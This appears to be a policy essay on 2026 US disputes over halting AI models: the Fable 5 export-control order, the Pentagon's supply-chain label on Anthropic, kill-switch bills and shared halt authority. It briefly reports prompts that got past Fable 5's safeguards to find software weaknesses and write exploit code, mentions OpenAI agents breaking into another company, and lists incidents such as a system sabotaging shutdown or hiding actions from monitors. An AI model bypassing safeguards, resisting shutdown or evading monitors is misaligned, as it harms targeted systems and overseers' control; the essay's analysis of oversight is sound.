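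### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models for all foreign nationals, including those it employs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The government has not published the letter or stated which law it relied on.

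Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting weaknesses than any other model and nearly every human expert. Only the safeguards keep that ability from Fable 5's users. If one method got past them, others might soon follow. Nobody can undo the theft of a hospital's records, whereas the government could reverse its order, and did so after 18 days. A fairly small chance of serious cyberattacks could justify a halt of that length.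 Officials may also have had intelligence they could not publish.

Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It found that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company also argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so if regulators recalled every model with a narrow bypass, they would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in law.

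The comparison with other models is good evidence that the halt prevented little harm. However, Anthropic chose the tests and had a lot of money at stake. It reports that the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extremely strong. If so, the original danger was probably small, although officials could not have known this on 12 June without doing the tests.

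The order was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal could have used the same prompts as a foreign one, so barring foreigners would have left much of the risk in place even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The government apparently used export controls because they were available, but they are designed to restrict who may have a technology, not to assess whether it is safe.

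The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new screening program that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models, as well as computing power for their own tests. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

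These promises may well make later models safer, and some continued work the company was already doing. But a company has little bargaining power against a government that can shut down its main product without publishing a reason. The next official to use this power could ask for something unrelated to safety.

Both sides would have been better off with an agreed threshold. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft scores a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon method would score very low on the first measure. A government should not simply adopt a scale written by the companies it regulates, but it could use a similar one to explain an order, and a court could then check the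 explanation.

### The Pentagon's objection to a designer's control

In the other dispute, the government objected to how much Anthropic could restrict its model. The company's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk under a 2018 procurement law, and his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

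The department feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working when soldiers depended on it. One official said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad, which Anthropic suggested was a misunderstanding. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Whatever one thinks of autonomous weapons, the government's position has some merit, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. Voters can also remove a government that orders bad operations, but they cannot remove a supplier.

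Anthropic answered that it had no remote kill switch or back door into the Pentagon's systems. It had stated its restrictions openly in its contracts, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. The court dispute was therefore mainly about whether the Pentagon could label the company a security risk and stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, rather than whether the Pentagon had to use Claude itself.

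On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to keep it from doing authorised work, according to an Associated Press report on myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

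*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. A customer could refuse an update, but the court reasoned that the department cannot keep using an old model forever. By this reasoning, nearly every AI developer has the ability that made Anthropic a risk.

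At the hearing in May, both judges in the later majority also stressed how little anyone understands such models. Katsas called Claude unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They were right that a buyer cannot inspect a model to find out what its designer has trained it to refuse. But the same is true of the models that would replace Claude, so it is a reason to distrust all of them equally.

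Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

A federal court in California had ruled differently in August on a parallel label under another law, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. The Washington court did not dispute that ruling but considered the 2018 law broader.

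Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests seldom succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December, so the label remains in effect.

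The case is a warning about relying on courts to correct a wrongful order. In April the court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. The full ruling came about three weeks after the 180-day deadline for removing Claude. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, the order will have had its practical effect for many months.

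It also puts lawmakers in an awkward position, because many of them want developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, while the appeals court has let the Pentagon treat a much weaker form of control as a danger. A contract could reconcile these aims by letting only the customer shut down its own copy and listing in advance the few conditions, if any, under which the developer may withhold service. Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on those conditions, but customers with less contentious uses may find it easier.

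### Bills that would require a kill switch

California's legislature passed the first prominent American bill on this subject, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy under their control and to describe when they would do so, but it left the decision to the developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. A small model that controls a power station may need a stop mechanism more than a large one that writes advertisements.

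The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917, would let the government order a halt. The draft that Lieu published covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, but only if the company offers them to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The homeland security secretary would update these definitions annually.

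Each company would have to be able to take four measures:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The secretary could order any proportionate measure after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or acting in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

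This is more specific than anything the government relied on in June. A company would have to keep the model and its records, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the appeals court in Washington.

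The bill would probably not have covered the June dispute, because finding a way past a model's safeguards does not show that the model is sabotaging, hiding or pursuing a goal of its own. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's agents were still in a test when they broke into another company, which could delay the response to an emergency. But "loss of control" could also include a fairly ordinary fault, because a system that disobeys an instruction in a "high-stakes context" may qualify. A secretary who wanted to stop a particular company could use such a fault as a justification.

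The penalties may also be too small to deter the largest companies. Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that earns $50 billion a year from its models takes in about $137 million a day, so it could lose less by paying the fine than by shutting down. The government could also ask a court to intervene, and few companies would want to defy one openly. But as the German broadcaster DW notes, the act would still depend on the companies' cooperation.

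Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the kill switch with the companies. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate on 16 September to fast-track the bill, a step that needed every senator's consent. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay.

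His bill avoids giving a politician power over a company's product. But developers can already halt models on their own servers, so the bill would add little when a developer is able to stop a model but unwilling to do so. It would help most with systems whose developers have neglected to build a working shutdown mechanism.

Neither bill has become law. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that Congress had no timetable for voting on any of the AI safety bills before the Senate. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that there was essentially no chance left of action before the November elections. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Lieu and Kennedy will have to reintroduce theirs unless this Congress passes them by early January 2027.

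On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch. The order can direct state agencies, but California would need a new law to impose the general duty on developers that he vetoed in 2024. He leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can revoke the order.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that evaluators work inside AI laboratories and that companies coordinate checks as their models reach new levels of ability. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators, according to Perez. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had called for an international ability to control the pace of automated AI development.

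Evaluators inside a company could see a warning sign weeks before a regulator received a report, and might notice that staff were ignoring it. But seeing a danger does not give them the right to stop anything, and a company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can limit what they see or ask them to leave. Perez therefore wants evaluators and supervising authorities to have a legal right to the evidence that a halt would depend on. He also objects that proposals about the pace of development do not settle who can stop a system that is already running.

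### Should one party hold the switch, or several?

Perez proposes spreading the ability to halt an agentic system across several parties. Every party that controls a point where the system can be stopped would have to keep that stop working, and authorities would gain an emergency power to order infrastructure firms to use theirs. If the developer could not or would not act, the deployer or the cloud company still could.

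Spreading the power to interfere has a drawback, which depends on whether each party can act alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer, a cloud company and a regulator can all halt a system. In a dangerous incident, each has a 70 per cent chance of halting it in time. In a month when nothing is wrong, each has a 2 per cent chance of halting it by mistake. Assume also that the three make their mistakes independently.

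| Rule | Chance of halting a dangerous system in time | Chance of a needless halt in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party can halt | 70% | 2% |
| Any of the three can halt alone | 97% | 5.9% |
| Two of the three must agree | 78% | 0.1% |

Letting anyone act alone is best when needless halts do little harm, as at Toyota. Requiring two parties to agree is better when a halt would close a service that hospitals depend on, though agreeing takes time, which the table leaves out. A law could use both rules, letting any party pause a system for an hour but requiring two to agree to keep it off for a week.

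The advantage disappears if the parties rely on one another. If each of the three expects the others to act, and this cuts its own chance of halting in time from 70 to 30 per cent, the chance that at least one does so is only 66 per cent. That is lower than the 70 per cent chance with a single party who knows the job is theirs. The riders at Davis station may have made this mistake, and three companies looking at the same alarm might too. Perez's duty therefore needs a named party who must act first, with the others as a reserve. The parties also need separate information, because a cloud company and a regulator that both rely on the developer's report will be wrong whenever the report is.

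### Objections to giving anyone the power

The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the objection that superintelligent systems created in the United States would still overwhelm Britain. This objection is a good reason to doubt that a British switch would protect Britain from a system running in Texas, but it is a much weaker argument against a switch for systems that British hospitals and banks use, because the authorities could order those organisations to disconnect a dangerous agent wherever its developer is based.

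President Trump has opposed mandatory controls on new models. An executive order that he signed on 2 June provides that its section on advanced models does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release. Supporters of this approach fear that officials would delay useful products and help foreign competitors. Ten days after he signed the order, his administration used export controls to shut down two models that were already on sale. The government could therefore halt a model without a formal power created for that purpose, but the lack of one meant that there was no published threshold, deadline or special procedure for appeal.

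Anyone who can halt a widely used system can also threaten to do so. Shortly before an election, a government might claim an emergency and shut down an AI service that its opponents' campaigns rely on. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by naming the official and requiring a report to Congress, but it sets no expiry date for orders. If orders lapsed after a week unless a court extended them, the government would have to defend its evidence early, and the company would no longer have to wait months for a ruling.

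If no public body has the power to interfere, a few companies have sole control over systems that many people need, and they could abuse that control too. A company could cut off a critic or a competitor and call it a safety measure. Any law that requires a stop mechanism should therefore also limit when the company may use it against a customer.

Wrongful halts raise the question of who should pay. In 2011 health officials in Hamburg blamed Spanish cucumbers for an *E. coli* outbreak that killed about 50 people. The source turned out to be sprouts, but by then people across Europe had stopped buying Spanish vegetables. With lives at risk, a warning on incomplete evidence may have been justified. Growers who had done nothing wrong still lost their crops, and the EU set aside more than €200 million to compensate vegetable producers.

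Lieu's draft does not provide for compensation. If a government had to pay for every mistaken halt, its officials might wait too long, and taxpayers would sometimes reward a company for building something that looked dangerous. If it never had to pay, it would have less reason to check its evidence or lift an order promptly. The government could pay nothing for the first few days, then compensate companies and their customers if a court finds that it had no reasonable grounds to continue. That would leave officials free to act in an emergency but give the government a financial reason to keep reviewing the case afterwards.

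In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They call societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. A bank with good security and separate backups, for example, is safer from an AI-assisted attack whether or not anyone halts the model behind it. Resilience also helps against models that people have downloaded, which no developer or regulator can switch off.

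Resilience makes the power to halt an AI system easier to use. An official who knows that hospitals can manage for a week without the system can order a halt on weaker evidence than one who fears that patients will die as soon as it stops. But resilience cannot replace that power where people could not recover from the harm, and preparing for every kind of failure is expensive.
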